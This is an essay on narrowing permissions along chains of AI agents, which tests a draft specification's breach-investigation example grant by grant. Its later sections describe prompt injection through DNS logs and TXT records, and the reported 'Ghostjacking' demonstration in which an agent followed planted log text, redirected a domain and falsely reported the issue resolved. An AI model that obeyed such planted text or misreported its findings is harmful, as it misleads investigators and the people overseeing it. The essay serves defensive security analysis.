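# Narrowing Permissions Along a Chain of AI Agents: A Security Breach Investigation

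## How authority passes from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or running a command, and other software carries them out. Agents now often split up a task, and an agent that hands part of its work to another usually has to hand over some access too. This can form a chain of agents, each passing work to the next. Monotonic narrowing, also called attenuation, is the rule that each agent in the chain may receive no more access than the one before it had.

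Suppose a coordinating agent suspects that an intruder has broken into a company's network. It asks a forensics agent to examine one host (a machine on the network). The forensics agent asks a third agent, the log reader, to fetch that host's DNS logs.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. A DNS log records which host looked up which name, when, and usually what answer came back. Investigators want these records because malicious software often has to look up the address of the server that controls it. The records are kept in a log store, also called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and lets people or programs search them. Access to the log store is sensitive because a company's DNS logs show roughly which sites every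 employee's machine has contacted.

### Three ways to give the log reader access

The coordinator could share its own credential, meaning the password, key or token that the log store accepts as proof of access. Because the coordinator oversees the whole investigation, its credential opens every log source, for every host, over the whole period that the store retains. A log reader with a copy can read all of that, although its job concerns one host. The log store also cannot tell the two agents apart. Access tokens on the web are typically bearer tokens, and *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that whoever holds a bearer token can use it without further proof of identity or intent.

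The company could instead give the log reader a standing account, which administrators set up once and the agent uses for every job. They can restrict the account to DNS logs, which excludes email and login records, but not to one host, because next week's investigation will concern a different one. So the log reader can read every host's DNS logs for the whole retained period, and it keeps that access between investigations. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts standing permissions for routine tasks where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to reverse. Reading security logs probably doesn't qualify, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examined five documented incidents involving coding agents or developer credentials and identified four kinds of failure, including credentials that authorise far more, and last far longer, than the task requires.

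The forensics agent could instead issue a grant for this task alone. A grant is a record of what an agent may do, on which resources, within which limits and until when. This one would let the log reader search only the suspect host's DNS logs from a single day, and nothing else in the store. The access would end when the grant expires. However, a person or program has to choose the limits for every task, and if they choose the wrong day, the log reader will miss the evidence. The log store also has to be able to enforce the limits, and not every store can.

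### Chains, ceilings and checks

The forensics agent can issue such a grant only if it has received one itself. The grants form a delegation chain, which runs from the accountable person or organisation, through each agent that delegates, to the agent that acts. Here the company's security team gives the coordinator the first grant in the chain, called the root grant, and no later grant can exceed it. Niyikiza (2026) states the rule for each step in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a draft submitted to the body that publishes internet standards: "authority can stay the same or narrow, but never widen."

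*Intelligent AI Delegation* sets a stricter rule. An agent that delegates part of its task must pass on only a strict subset of its resources, which means it must withhold at least one. This rule is slightly odd, although it sounds safer. An agent must withhold something even when the next agent needs everything, and it can comply by withholding one permission that nobody would have used.

Whether the grant fits the job matters more. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on secure programming, uses the card game Solitaire to show what can happen without it. The game needs only some processor time and memory, a window to draw in and the player's clicks, but ordinary operating systems run it with all of the user's authority. A malicious copy could therefore do anything to the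 user's files that the user could. Monotonic narrowing doesn't guarantee least privilege. The coordinator could pass its root grant unchanged to the forensics agent, and the forensics agent could pass it unchanged to the log reader, without either breaking the rule.

Least privilege and monotonic narrowing can conflict. In an example from an article published by O'Reilly, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it. Least privilege suggests that only the banking agent should be able to move money. Under monotonic narrowing, though, the bookkeeping agent must hold that permission before it can pass it on. Similarly, in the breach investigation, the forensics agent must hold access to the DNS logs even if it never reads them itself. The banking agent could have its own permission to move money instead, but that brings back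 the standing account.

A grant limits an agent only if an enforcement point applies it. An enforcement point is the software that checks each request against the grant and allows or refuses it. It has to run outside the agent because, as *Agent Authenticator* explains, content that subverts an agent can also subvert safeguards running in the same process.

Prompt injection, a routine hazard for language models, is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as instructions. DNS logs could plausibly carry it, because an intruder who controls a host can choose which names it looks up and spell out words in them. If the log reader tried to follow a planted instruction to search the finance director's machine, the search would succeed with the coordinator's credential. The enforcement point would refuse it if the log reader held only a grant for one other host. Niyikiza argues more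 generally that each step should pass on only the authority the next one needs, because an injected instruction, a model's own error or a takeover of the agent can put any excess to use.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its access while working as its programmers intended. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

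Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between the two. Some applications soon turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable permission for a specific operation that its holder can use and, where allowed, pass on. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The capability both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot give one to the compiler.

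A log reader with a standing account is in much the same position as the compiler. Any agent that can send it requests can name any host, and the log store checks only the log reader's own permission, which covers every host's DNS logs. If the requester has to supply the grant for the search, it can't use the log reader to get logs it couldn't read itself.

### Where the rule comes from

Capabilities were about ten years old when Tymshare lost its billing records. Miller traces them to a design for computers that ran many people's programs at once, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn presented in 1965 and published in 1966. The system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated what the computation could do with it, for instance read or execute it.

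The design also included something very close to monotonic narrowing. A computation could create a subordinate computation and use an instruction called "grant" to copy capabilities into the subordinate's list. It could weaken a capability when granting it, for example by passing on the right to execute a segment but not to read it. It could pass on only capabilities that its own list already implied. The motive was debugging, since a program under test is likely to be faulty and the debugger ought to run it with access to as little of the user's other work as possible.

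Miller's thesis, forty years later, develops the idea for programs built from objects that send one another messages. In the object-capability model, an object can affect another only if it holds a reference to it. Suppose Bob and Carol are existing objects and Bob has no reference to Carol. He can get one only if a third object, Alice, has references to both and passes him the one to Carol. Alice can also give Bob weaker access than her own by passing him a reference to an intermediary that forwards only some of his messages to Carol. The grant for one host and one day works this way, with the forensics agent as Alice, the log reader as Bob and the log store as Carol.

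Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which covers every effect a program can bring about, including through others. If Bob may not write to the password file, but Alice may and will write whatever he asks, Bob has authority over the file without permission. Miller finds it unclear whether Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege was meant to limit permission or authority, and he calls the difference enormous. The distinction matters for agents because they spend much of their time asking each other for things. Even a log reader with perfectly narrow permissions can learn what is in the network traffic records if the forensics agent will look them up on request.

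In a delegation chain, "monotonic" means that permissions never grow from one step to the next. In the older literature on trust management, which studies how a program should use signed credentials to decide whether to allow a request, it means that adding a credential never removes a permission. A system can have both properties. In such a system, an agent that receives grants from two delegators can use both, and may end up with more access than either delegator had, even though each grant was properly narrowed.

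### What agents receive in practice

In the cases researchers have tested, agents tend to pass all their permissions to their sub-agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested command-line coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, by checking whether a sub-agent could write files outside the project's assigned folder. Across 45 runs covering nine combinations of tool and operating mode, the sub-agent could do so exactly when its parent could. On this test, the tools obeyed the weaker form of monotonic narrowing, since no sub-agent exceeded its parent's permissions, but they didn't reduce those permissions either. The experiment concerned files on a developer's machine, so the result might not hold for searches in a log store.

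Not all coding tools work this way. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode's sub-agents inherit only the parent's prohibitions.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined three common toolkits that developers use to build their own groups of agents. It ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None had built-in authorisation or any limit on what one agent could delegate to another. Developers can add both, but the study did not count how many do.

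Narrowing permissions is difficult partly because an agent that holds a static key usually can't make a weaker copy of it, so it has to hand over the whole key or nothing. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that agents use to call outside tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard web services use to issue limited access tokens.

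Narrowing a grant is of no use if the receiving software ignores it. An MCP server typically holds the credentials for the database or service behind it and acts on behalf of whichever agent calls. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed the code of 6,137 such servers and, in selected cases, ran them to see whether calls went through on an earlier caller's authorisation. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) lacked authorisation, cached it, or reused it across calls. If the company's log store sat behind a server that reused authorisation, the coordinator's first login would also open the store to the log reader, whatever the log reader's own grant allowed.

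## The breach investigation, tested grant by grant

The breach investigation comes from the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AIAM-1* (2026), a specification for controlling what AI agents may access. It is a version 0.1 draft dated 10 April 2026, not an adopted standard, and Kenneth Tannenbaum is its only named author. Tannenbaum (2026) acknowledges in the accompanying proposal, *RFC-0019*, that nobody has implemented the specification yet. (RFC is the initiative's own label here, not the internet standards series.) The specification also has no official test suite, and the AEGIS Initiative advises treating a developer's claim to follow it as indicative unless a third party has checked the claim. AEGIS has sent its position to the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which does not imply the center's endorsement.

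The draft is still useful for testing monotonic narrowing because it includes two complete grants, with values filled in, that anyone can compare.

### The chain as published

In the example, the coordinator works for the security team of a company called Acme. At 14:00 on 10 April, it finds signs that data is leaving host 10.0.5.42. It then delegates to the forensics agent, which delegates to the log reader. The AEGIS Initiative describes the coordinator's discovery in its chapter on sessions, the limited periods in which an agent may pursue one goal.

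Each grant covers one operation, "telemetry.query", which searches security data. In the log source column, "siem:" means the log store and the asterisk means everything in it. All times are UTC.

| Agent | Operation | Log source | Host | Time limit | Grant expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | telemetry.query | siem:* | not stated | "any timerange" | not stated |
| Forensics agent | telemetry.query | siem:network-flows | 10.0.5.42 | timerange_max: 72h | 11 April, 14:00 |
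| Log reader | telemetry.query | siem:dns-logs | 10.0.5.42 | timerange_max: 24h | 10 April, 20:00 |

The coordinator's row has gaps because the draft summarises that grant in only one line. The missing host presumably means any host. The missing expiry must be an omission, since the AEGIS Initiative requires every grant to have one.

Two of the draft's numbered rules apply to this chain. Under DEL-010, no sub-agent may receive delegated authority that "exceeds the delegating agent's authority at the point of delegation". DEL-023 requires the delegating agent to record an identifier, the two agents, the operations it passes on, the further constraints it has placed on them, the purpose, the expiry, and whether the delegation ends if the delegator loses its own authority. The operations must be a subset of the delegator's, and the delegation must expire no later than the delegator's own grant.

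DEL-023 explicitly requires a subset only for the list of operations. That list contains only "telemetry.query" at every step, so a program that compared only the lists would approve any log source, host or period. The other limits depend on DEL-010, which gives the principle but no method for comparing two grants.

### How to compare two grants

One way to make the comparison exact is to treat a grant as the set of requests it allows. A request to the log store names an operation, a log source, a host and a period of records, and it arrives at a particular moment. Call the operations a grant permits O, the log sources L, the hosts H, the periods T, and the moments at which the agent may use the grant E. Give the delegating agent's sets the number 1 and the recipient's the number 2. The recipient's grant is then a subset exactly when

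O₂ ⊆ O₁, L₂ ⊆ L₁, H₂ ⊆ H₁, T₂ ⊆ T₁ and E₂ ⊆ E₁,

where ⊆ means "lies within or equals". It is a strict subset if all five conditions hold and at least one of the recipient's sets is also smaller than the delegator's.

All five have to hold because tighter limits on one dimension don't compensate for a looser limit on another. A grant for one minute of DNS logs isn't a subset of a grant for ten years of network flows, because a delegator holding only the second grant may not read DNS logs at all.

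The test assumes that an agent may combine any permitted source with any permitted host and period. Some grants instead pair specific sources with specific hosts, such as network flows for host A and DNS logs for host B. If the holder tried to pass on DNS logs for host A, checking each dimension separately would wrongly allow it, because the holder's grant includes both DNS logs and host A. For such grants, a program has to compare the permitted combinations. The published grants are simpler, so the five conditions are enough for them.

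### From the coordinator to the forensics agent

The forensics agent's grant fits within the coordinator's on four dimensions and is narrower on three of them. The operation stays the same, but the grant narrows "siem:*" to "siem:network-flows", all hosts to one host, and "any timerange" to a 72-hour limit, however that limit is interpreted.

Nobody can check the fifth, because the coordinator's expiry is missing. Its grant would have to last until at least 14:00 on 11 April, when the forensics agent's grant expires. The only related date is the end of the coordinator's session for this investigation, 16 hours earlier, at 22:00 on 10 April. A session ending is not the same as a grant expiring, but the specification requires delegations tied to a session to end with it, and the example doesn't show whether this one is tied to the session. The first delegation passes if the coordinator's grant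 lasts long enough.

### From the forensics agent to the log reader

The draft doesn't establish that the second delegation is narrower. The forensics agent holds "siem:network-flows" but passes on "siem:dns-logs", and the draft never defines the first to include the second. The operation and the host stay the same, the time limit falls from 72 hours to 24, and the grant expires 18 hours earlier.

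Network flow records and DNS query logs are normally different kinds of record. A flow record summarises a connection by listing which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. It can show that the host contacted a DNS server, but usually not the name the host looked up, which the investigators want.

The delegation would pass if a company defined its network flows to include DNS logs, but the draft contains no such definition. The AEGIS Initiative requires enforcement software to support exact matches, wildcards, lists, negation and prefixes, and "siem:dns-logs" neither equals "siem:network-flows" nor begins with it. The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0003* (2026), an earlier specification in the same family, arranges operations in a hierarchy, with "telemetry.query" below "telemetry.*", but has no hierarchy for log sources.

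The draft is also inconsistent about what the text after "siem:" means. Here it is a type of log, but in some other examples it is part of a network address. One sample rule restricts agents to their own part of the network by denying any target that doesn't begin with "siem:10.0.". Read literally, that rule would also deny "siem:network-flows", whichever host the query concerned. Software can't determine whether one source includes another until someone defines what the names refer to.

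The printed values don't support the draft's conclusion that "The log reader cannot query anything the forensics agent couldn't query." If the two names refer to separate sources, the log reader can't make any query that the forensics agent could have made under its own delegated grant, which is close to the opposite of what the draft claims.

This is probably a slip. A shorter example earlier in the same chapter limits the forensics agent's grant only by host, with no restriction on log source, and under that grant the second delegation would pass. (The forensics agent might also have DNS access from somewhere else, but the example lists none.)

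The checks at query time might not catch this slip, though. In the draft's decision procedure, the enforcement point checks whether the agent making the request holds a valid grant for that operation and target. The log reader does, and nothing in that step compares its grant with the forensics agent's. So either something has to compare the two when the forensics agent issues the grant, or the enforcement point has to read the whole chain at every query. The earlier check could happen when the forensics agent creates the log reader, since the draft requires approval for creating a sub-agent and a statement of what authority it will receive.

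The draft also includes the audit record for the DNS query, with references to both delegations. An auditor who followed the references could find the mismatch, but only after the log reader had read the logs.

### Rejecting the grant or cutting it down

Software that does compare the grants could reject the second one. The forensics agent would get an error and could either ask the coordinator for access to DNS logs or carry on without them.

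It could instead keep only what the two grants have in common. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds delegation on this operation. Each agent's role has a scope of its own, and at each step the system intersects that scope with the scope of the agent before it:

scope of agent i = scope of agent i−1 ⊓ scope of agent i's role.

The ⊓ operation keeps permitted resources, types of action and classes of data only if they appear on both sides. It keeps prohibited combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email, if they appear on either side. The result can never exceed the previous agent's scope, because it includes only permissions that agent already had and keeps all of its prohibitions. Software outside the agents does the calculation, so the agents can't alter the result.

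In the published chain, {network flows} ∩ {DNS logs} is empty, so the log reader would receive a grant that doesn't let it read anything.

Both methods keep the log reader from the DNS logs, but they differ in how the agents find out. That difference matters more when the grants partly overlap. Suppose the forensics agent holds only network flows and tries to pass on both network flows and DNS logs. Rejection gives the log reader nothing until somebody corrects the request, while intersection gives it the network flows and drops the DNS logs. If the log store then answers a DNS search with an empty result instead of a refusal, the log reader may report that the host made no suspicious lookups, even though it never saw the DNS logs.

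Rejection therefore seems the better default. Intersection suits systems like Muruaga's, where each role has a fixed maximum and the delegating agent doesn't tailor the grant to the task. Even then, the software should report which permissions it removed and probably treat an empty result as an error.

Some software breaks the rule by letting a newer limit replace the older one. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS AGP-1 Policy Evaluation & Capability Resolution* (2026) does this when one operation inherits from a more general one. If both set a value for the same limit, the more specific operation's value applies, even if it is looser. *RFC-0003* applies the stricter value instead. Both documents cover how operations inherit limits, not how agents delegate, so they don't contradict DEL-010. But a developer could easily reuse the inheritance code for delegation. If the forensics agent held a 72-hour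 limit and wrote 96 hours into the log reader's grant, the log reader would get 96 hours under replacement and 72 under the stricter-value rule.

### What the time limit limits

In the test so far, we have assumed that a 24-hour limit lets the log reader see less than a 72-hour limit. That depends on what "timerange_max" means, which the draft doesn't define.

The name suggests a cap on the length of a single query. The log reader's cap is 24 hours and the forensics agent's is 72, so the log reader's permitted queries are a strict subset of the forensics agent's on this dimension. But the cap doesn't restrict which 24 hours a query covers, so the log reader can ask for yesterday, then the day before, and so on back to the oldest record. If the store keeps 90 days of logs, the log reader can read them all in 90 queries and the forensics agent can in 30.

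The subset test can therefore pass without protecting any data. It compares requests one at a time, but confidentiality depends on an agent's reachable data, meaning everything it can read through all the requests its grant allows, combined. Under a cap on query length, both agents can still read the host's whole retained history in their respective log sources. The specification also allows limits on how many queries an agent may make in a given time. Such a limit would slow the log reader down, but the log reader could still read any particular day.

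"24h" could also mean the 24 hours before each query. Security tools commonly work this way: Palo Alto Networks' *Create network query* offers the last 24 hours as a preset, and *Analytical Query Patterns for AI Agents* phrases a standard search as what happened "in the last {hours} hours". At any one moment, the last 24 hours lie within the last 72, so the test passes again. This reading does restrict the reachable data, but the window moves forward with each new query.

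If both grants take effect at 14:00 on 10 April, the log reader can at first read back to 14:00 on 9 April. By the time its grant expires at 20:00, it has had access to 30 hours of records, not 24. It also loses access to the oldest records as time passes. If the host looked up the intruder's server at 14:30 on 9 April, a log reader that starts work at 15:00 the next day will miss the record of that lookup. This is odd for an investigation, because the earliest records may well show how the intruder got in.

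A moving window can also run past the end of a fixed one. If the forensics agent may read records up to 14:00 on 10 April and grants the log reader "the last 24 hours" at exactly that time, the log reader's window fits. A minute later, it includes a minute of records that the forensics agent can't read. A check at the moment of delegation would approve this grant, even though it breaks the rule almost immediately.

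Fixed start and end times avoid these problems. One period lies within another if it starts no earlier and ends no later, and the result is the same whenever someone checks. The table compares what each agent could reach in its own log source, again assuming both grants take effect at 14:00 on 10 April.

| Meaning of the limit | Forensics agent (72 hours) | Log reader (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single query | everything retained | everything retained |
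| Hours before each query | 7 April, 14:00 to 11 April, 14:00 | 9 April, 14:00 to 10 April, 20:00 |
| Fixed start and end | 7 April, 14:00 to 10 April, 14:00 | 9 April, 14:00 to 10 April, 14:00 |

Software can't reliably convert the published limits into fixed times afterwards, because DEL-023 requires an expiry field but no time of issue, and the record therefore gives no time to count back from. So the delegating agent has to write the dates itself.

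One drawback of fixed times is that they exclude anything the intruder does after 14:00 on 10 April, so somebody has to issue another grant if the investigators want to follow later activity.

### How much each step must narrow

DEL-010 is slightly ambiguous about whether an agent may grant as much authority as it holds. It requires authority to narrow, which suggests that each grant must be smaller than the last, but its next sentence forbids only grants that exceed the delegator's. DEL-023 requires the delegating agent to state how it has further constrained the operations, but doesn't specify whether it may answer "not at all".

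Requiring every dimension to shrink at every step would be unworkable. The forensics agent's grant already covers a single host, so narrowing it again would leave the log reader with no host to read. The operation is "telemetry.query" throughout and can't be narrowed either, so even the first delegation would fail. In general, a grant that covers n hosts could pass to at most n−1 further agents in a chain, because each would have to receive at least one host fewer than the last.

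A milder rule would require at least one dimension to shrink, which is the strict subset proposed in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Under that rule, a log reader that handed its unfinished search to an identical replacement would have to reduce at least one dimension, even if it only made the expiry time one second earlier.

Other designs allow equal grants. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step to the next, though it can stay the same. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, another draft, uses "monotonic scope-narrowing" to mean that no later delegation may expand the policy. DEL-010 makes most sense if it also allows equal grants.

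### The repaired chain

Two changes repair the example. First, the forensics agent receives DNS logs as well as network flows, so that it has DNS logs to pass on. Second, both time limits become fixed periods ending at 14:00 on 10 April, when the coordinator found the signs of a breach. The expiry times for the forensics agent and the log reader stay as published. The coordinator's grant had no expiry time, so this version adds the earliest one that works.

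| Agent | Operation | Log sources | Host | Records from | Records to | Grant expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | telemetry.query | all | all | oldest retained | newest retained | 11 April, 14:00 |
| Forensics agent | telemetry.query | network flows, DNS logs | 10.0.5.42 | 7 April, 14:00 | 10 April, 14:00 | 11 April, 14:00 |
| Log reader | telemetry.query | DNS logs | 10.0.5.42 | 9 April, 14:00 | 10 April, 14:00 | 10 April, 20:00 |

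When the coordinator delegates to the forensics agent, the operation and expiry stay the same, but the grant covers fewer log sources, fewer hosts and a shorter period. When the forensics agent delegates to the log reader, the operation and host stay the same, but the log sources fall from two to one, the period narrows from three days to the last of those days, and the grant expires earlier. Each delegated grant is a strict subset of the one before it, although neither is narrower on every dimension.

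The log reader's grant must also lie within the coordinator's, because a subset of a subset is a subset. Software can therefore check a long chain one step at a time, provided it checks every step.

With fixed periods, narrowing the log reader's permitted requests also narrows the data it can reach. It can read only one host's DNS logs for one day, however many searches it makes.

The repair gives the forensics agent more access than it had in the published chain. It can now read three days of DNS logs, although the log reader needs only one. The coordinator could tighten this by pairing sources with periods, allowing three days of network flows but only one day of DNS logs. The software would then have to compare these pairs instead of comparing sources and periods separately. The coordinator could also issue the DNS grant directly to the log reader, so that the forensics agent would need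 no DNS access. But the coordinator would then have to know at the outset that the investigation will need DNS logs, and from which day, and often the forensics agent will discover that only after looking at the network flows.

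## What an attacker gains by taking over each agent

The log reader has the smallest grant in the repaired chain, but it is probably the easiest of the three agents to take over. It reads the DNS logs of a machine that an intruder may control, and the intruder can write part of those logs.

### Hostile text in the logs

A domain name can be up to 253 characters long, so an intruder can fit a sentence or two into a name that the host looks up. The answers can hold more text. The owner of a domain can publish TXT records, which Splunk's *Machine Learning in Security* describes as the most flexible DNS record type because they can contain any text. Companies mostly use them to prove that they own a domain or to help others detect forged email. If the suspect host requests a TXT record from the intruder's domain and the log keeps the answers, the log will contain whatever the intruder wrote.

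An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for a model to visit it. Security logs record what attackers do, so the attack itself delivers the instructions to the log, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. The instructions then stay in storage until an analyst's model reads them, according to Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*.

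Narrowing the log reader's permissions helps a little. If it can read only one host's records for one day, it never sees text planted elsewhere in the log store. But the coordinator chose that host because it looks compromised, so its logs are the most likely to contain hostile text.

Attackers have put their own material in DNS. DomainTools' *Malware in DNS* (2025) describes prank software from 2021 and 2022 that was split into pieces and stored in the TXT records of several hundred subdomains. It also describes commands stored in DNS for fetching further malware. The SANS Internet Storm Center found TXT records containing strings designed to attack databases and web pages.

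There is less evidence of attackers using DNS to send text to language models. Digital Watch's *Hackers hide malware using DNS TXT records* attributes such a finding to researchers at DomainTools, but DomainTools' own article covers only malware and commands. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found on its platform in March 2026 that contained text meant to manipulate its AI detection systems, though that text was in programs rather than logs.

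The clearest case involving security logs is a demonstration by the security company Tenet at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. A firewall blocked a malicious web request and copied its text into a log. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log, redirected the company's domain to one the attacker controlled, and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet, which sells protection against this kind of attack, says it succeeds against Claude Code nine times in ten.

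Narrow permissions would have stopped only part of this attack. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the agent could redirect the domain because it had write access to the domain's settings as well as read access to the logs. The log reader in the breach investigation can only search logs, so it couldn't have changed the settings, but it could still have reported the issue as resolved.

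### How much data each agent can reach

Suppose the company has 2,000 hosts and five log sources, and keeps its logs for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. We can measure an agent's reachable data in host-source-hours, where one unit is one hour of logs from one source for one host. An agent's total is the number of hosts, sources and hours it can read, multiplied together.

| Agent and what it holds | Hosts | Log sources | Hours | Host-source-hours |
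|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, root grant | 2,000 | 5 | 2,160 | 21,600,000 |
| Forensics agent, repaired chain | 1 | 2 | 72 | 144 |
| Log reader, repaired chain | 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Log reader, with only a 24-hour cap on each query | 1 | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Log reader, standing account for DNS logs | 2,000 | 1 | 2,160 | 4,320,000 |
| Log reader, coordinator's credential | 2,000 | 5 | 2,160 | 21,600,000 |

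With the coordinator's credential, a hijacked log reader could read 900,000 times as much as it can in the repaired chain. Restricting the log source cuts the total by a factor of 5, fixing the day by a factor of 90, and restricting the host by a factor of 2,000. If the log store enforced the source and the day but ignored the host, the log reader could reach 48,000 host-source-hours.

If the only limit were a cap on query length, the log reader could still retrieve all of the host's retained DNS history by repeating queries, which would give it 2,160 host-source-hours instead of 24.

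This count's biggest fault is that it treats every hour of logs as equally sensitive. An hour of DNS logs from a manager's laptop might show that she is consulting a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic, while a month of logs from a printer might show nothing of interest. An hour of login records could show an attacker which accounts to try next. So an attacker who could choose 24 host-source-hours from the store might do more harm than one who received a million at random.

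The 24 hours of logs available to the log reader may be of especially little use to this intruder, who already controls the host and could have recorded its lookups directly. They would be more useful to an outsider, or to an intruder who wanted to know what the investigators can see.

The count also covers only what an attacker could read, not how they would get the records out of the company or what an agent can do besides search logs.

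### One compromised agent at a time

An attacker who takes over the log reader can read 24 host-source-hours of logs until 20:00 on 10 April. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026), like Muruaga, limits an agent to the intersection of the unexpired permissions along its chain. The limit holds however persuasive the planted text is, as long as the enforcement point checks each request without relying on the model's judgement.

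The forensics agent can reach six times as much, though still a tiny share of the store, and its grant lasts until 14:00 on 11 April. Its place in the chain matters more, because it chooses which day the log reader searches, and the coordinator learns about the DNS logs only through it. An attacker who controlled it could send the log reader to the wrong day or discard an accurate report.

If network flow records are the only raw data the forensics agent reads, the intruder has little chance of reaching it directly, because those records have almost no room for written instructions. The most likely way to take it over is probably through the log reader's report.

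If the attacker controls the coordinator, narrowing the other two grants does nothing. The coordinator can search all 21,600,000 host-source-hours itself, or issue a new grant to any agent that will do it. Only the root grant limits the coordinator, and here it covers everything. Stealing the coordinator's key would give an attacker the same reach without having to mislead a model. The coordinator may also be exposed to hostile text, since in the published example it finds the signs of the breach and so presumably reads logs or alerts.

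Narrowing therefore leaves most of the risk to confidentiality with the coordinator. If harm were proportional to the count, the two agents would contribute equally to the company's expected loss only if attacks on the log reader succeeded 900,000 times as often as attacks on the coordinator. The figures are invented and the assumption is crude, but an error of a factor of a thousand wouldn't change the conclusion.

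The security team could respond by keeping raw log text away from the coordinator, or by giving it a smaller root grant for each investigation. But a coordinator limited to one host can't detect a breach on the other 1,999, so some other program would have to watch them.

### Permissions go down and findings come up

Tallam claims only that this kind of control limits what an agent may do, and excludes "what the model is induced to say". That exclusion matters in an investigation because the log reader's only job is to report to the forensics agent.

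Suppose planted text leads the log reader to report that it found nothing suspicious. All its searches were within its grant, so the enforcement point allowed them. The forensics agent passes the report on, and the coordinator closes the investigation. The coordinator had permission to read the DNS logs itself and would have seen the intruder's lookups there, but the report gave it no reason to look.

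Pandey and Bhujang tested whether hostile text could produce reports like this, using artificial logs and GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Without defences, the model gave a misleading summary in up to 96% of cases, though that rate may not carry over to current agents. In the most successful attack, the model left the malicious activity out, played it down, or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never labelled the activity as harmless, so a program that scanned the summaries for an explicit all-clear would have missed nearly all of these failures.

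A false alarm could also help the attacker. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* (security operations centre) lists decoy investigations among the possible effects of hostile log text, along with suppressed detections and agents that can't reach any conclusion. If the log reader falsely reported that the intruder had moved to the finance director's machine, the coordinator might authorise a search of that machine and, through the forensics agent, grant the same log reader access to that machine's DNS logs. Each new grant would obey monotonic narrowing, even though the attacker had in effect chosen the machine.

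Planted instructions can also reach agents higher in the chain through the report. Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects software errors and has its own AI agent, Seer. According to SC Media, Seer read a fake error report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own finding. A coding agent relied on the finding and ran the attacker's program. The same thing would happen in the breach investigation if the coordinator followed an instruction quoted in the log reader's report. The log reader's permission would still cover 24 host-source-hours, but its authority, which Miller defines as everything it can bring about through others, would extend to whatever the coordinator would do in response to the report.

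Audit records help only partly. The record AEGIS specifies for the DNS query shows who searched which log and on whose behalf, but not whether the log reader's report matched the search results. To check that, an auditor would have to rerun the search while the log entries still exist. In AEGIS's example, an auditor asks about the query six months later, when a store that keeps logs for 90 days would already have deleted them.

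### Checking what the log reader reports

The forensics agent can check the log reader's report against the host's network flows, which it can already access in the repaired chain. A sentence planted in the DNS logs won't appear there. If the flows show a large transfer to an unfamiliar address and the log reader reports no unusual lookups, somebody should examine the DNS logs again. The mismatch proves nothing by itself, because malware can contact a numerical address without looking up a name. The two accounts can also agree when data has been stolen, since an intruder may send it through a service that the company uses every day. Each source needs a separate reader, because a single hijacked agent could falsify both accounts.

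Running the same search several times takes fewer resources but offers weaker protection. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, a tool in which a model reads sample lines and writes a program to search the full log. The paper suggests, among other safeguards, generating the program several times and comparing the results. This should catch errors that vary from run to run, but it would miss those caused by planted text that misleads the model the same way each time. Sieve limits how much log text the model sees, because ordinary code reads the rest, but a carefully written sample line could still lead the model to produce a plausible program that returns the wrong records.

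Software can also label text from the logs, and any report that quotes it, as untrusted data from an outsider and instruct the model not to follow commands in it. Pandey and Bhujang found that such labels, combined with a restricted set of permitted answers, cut the average success rate of their attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%, but an intruder can try more than once.

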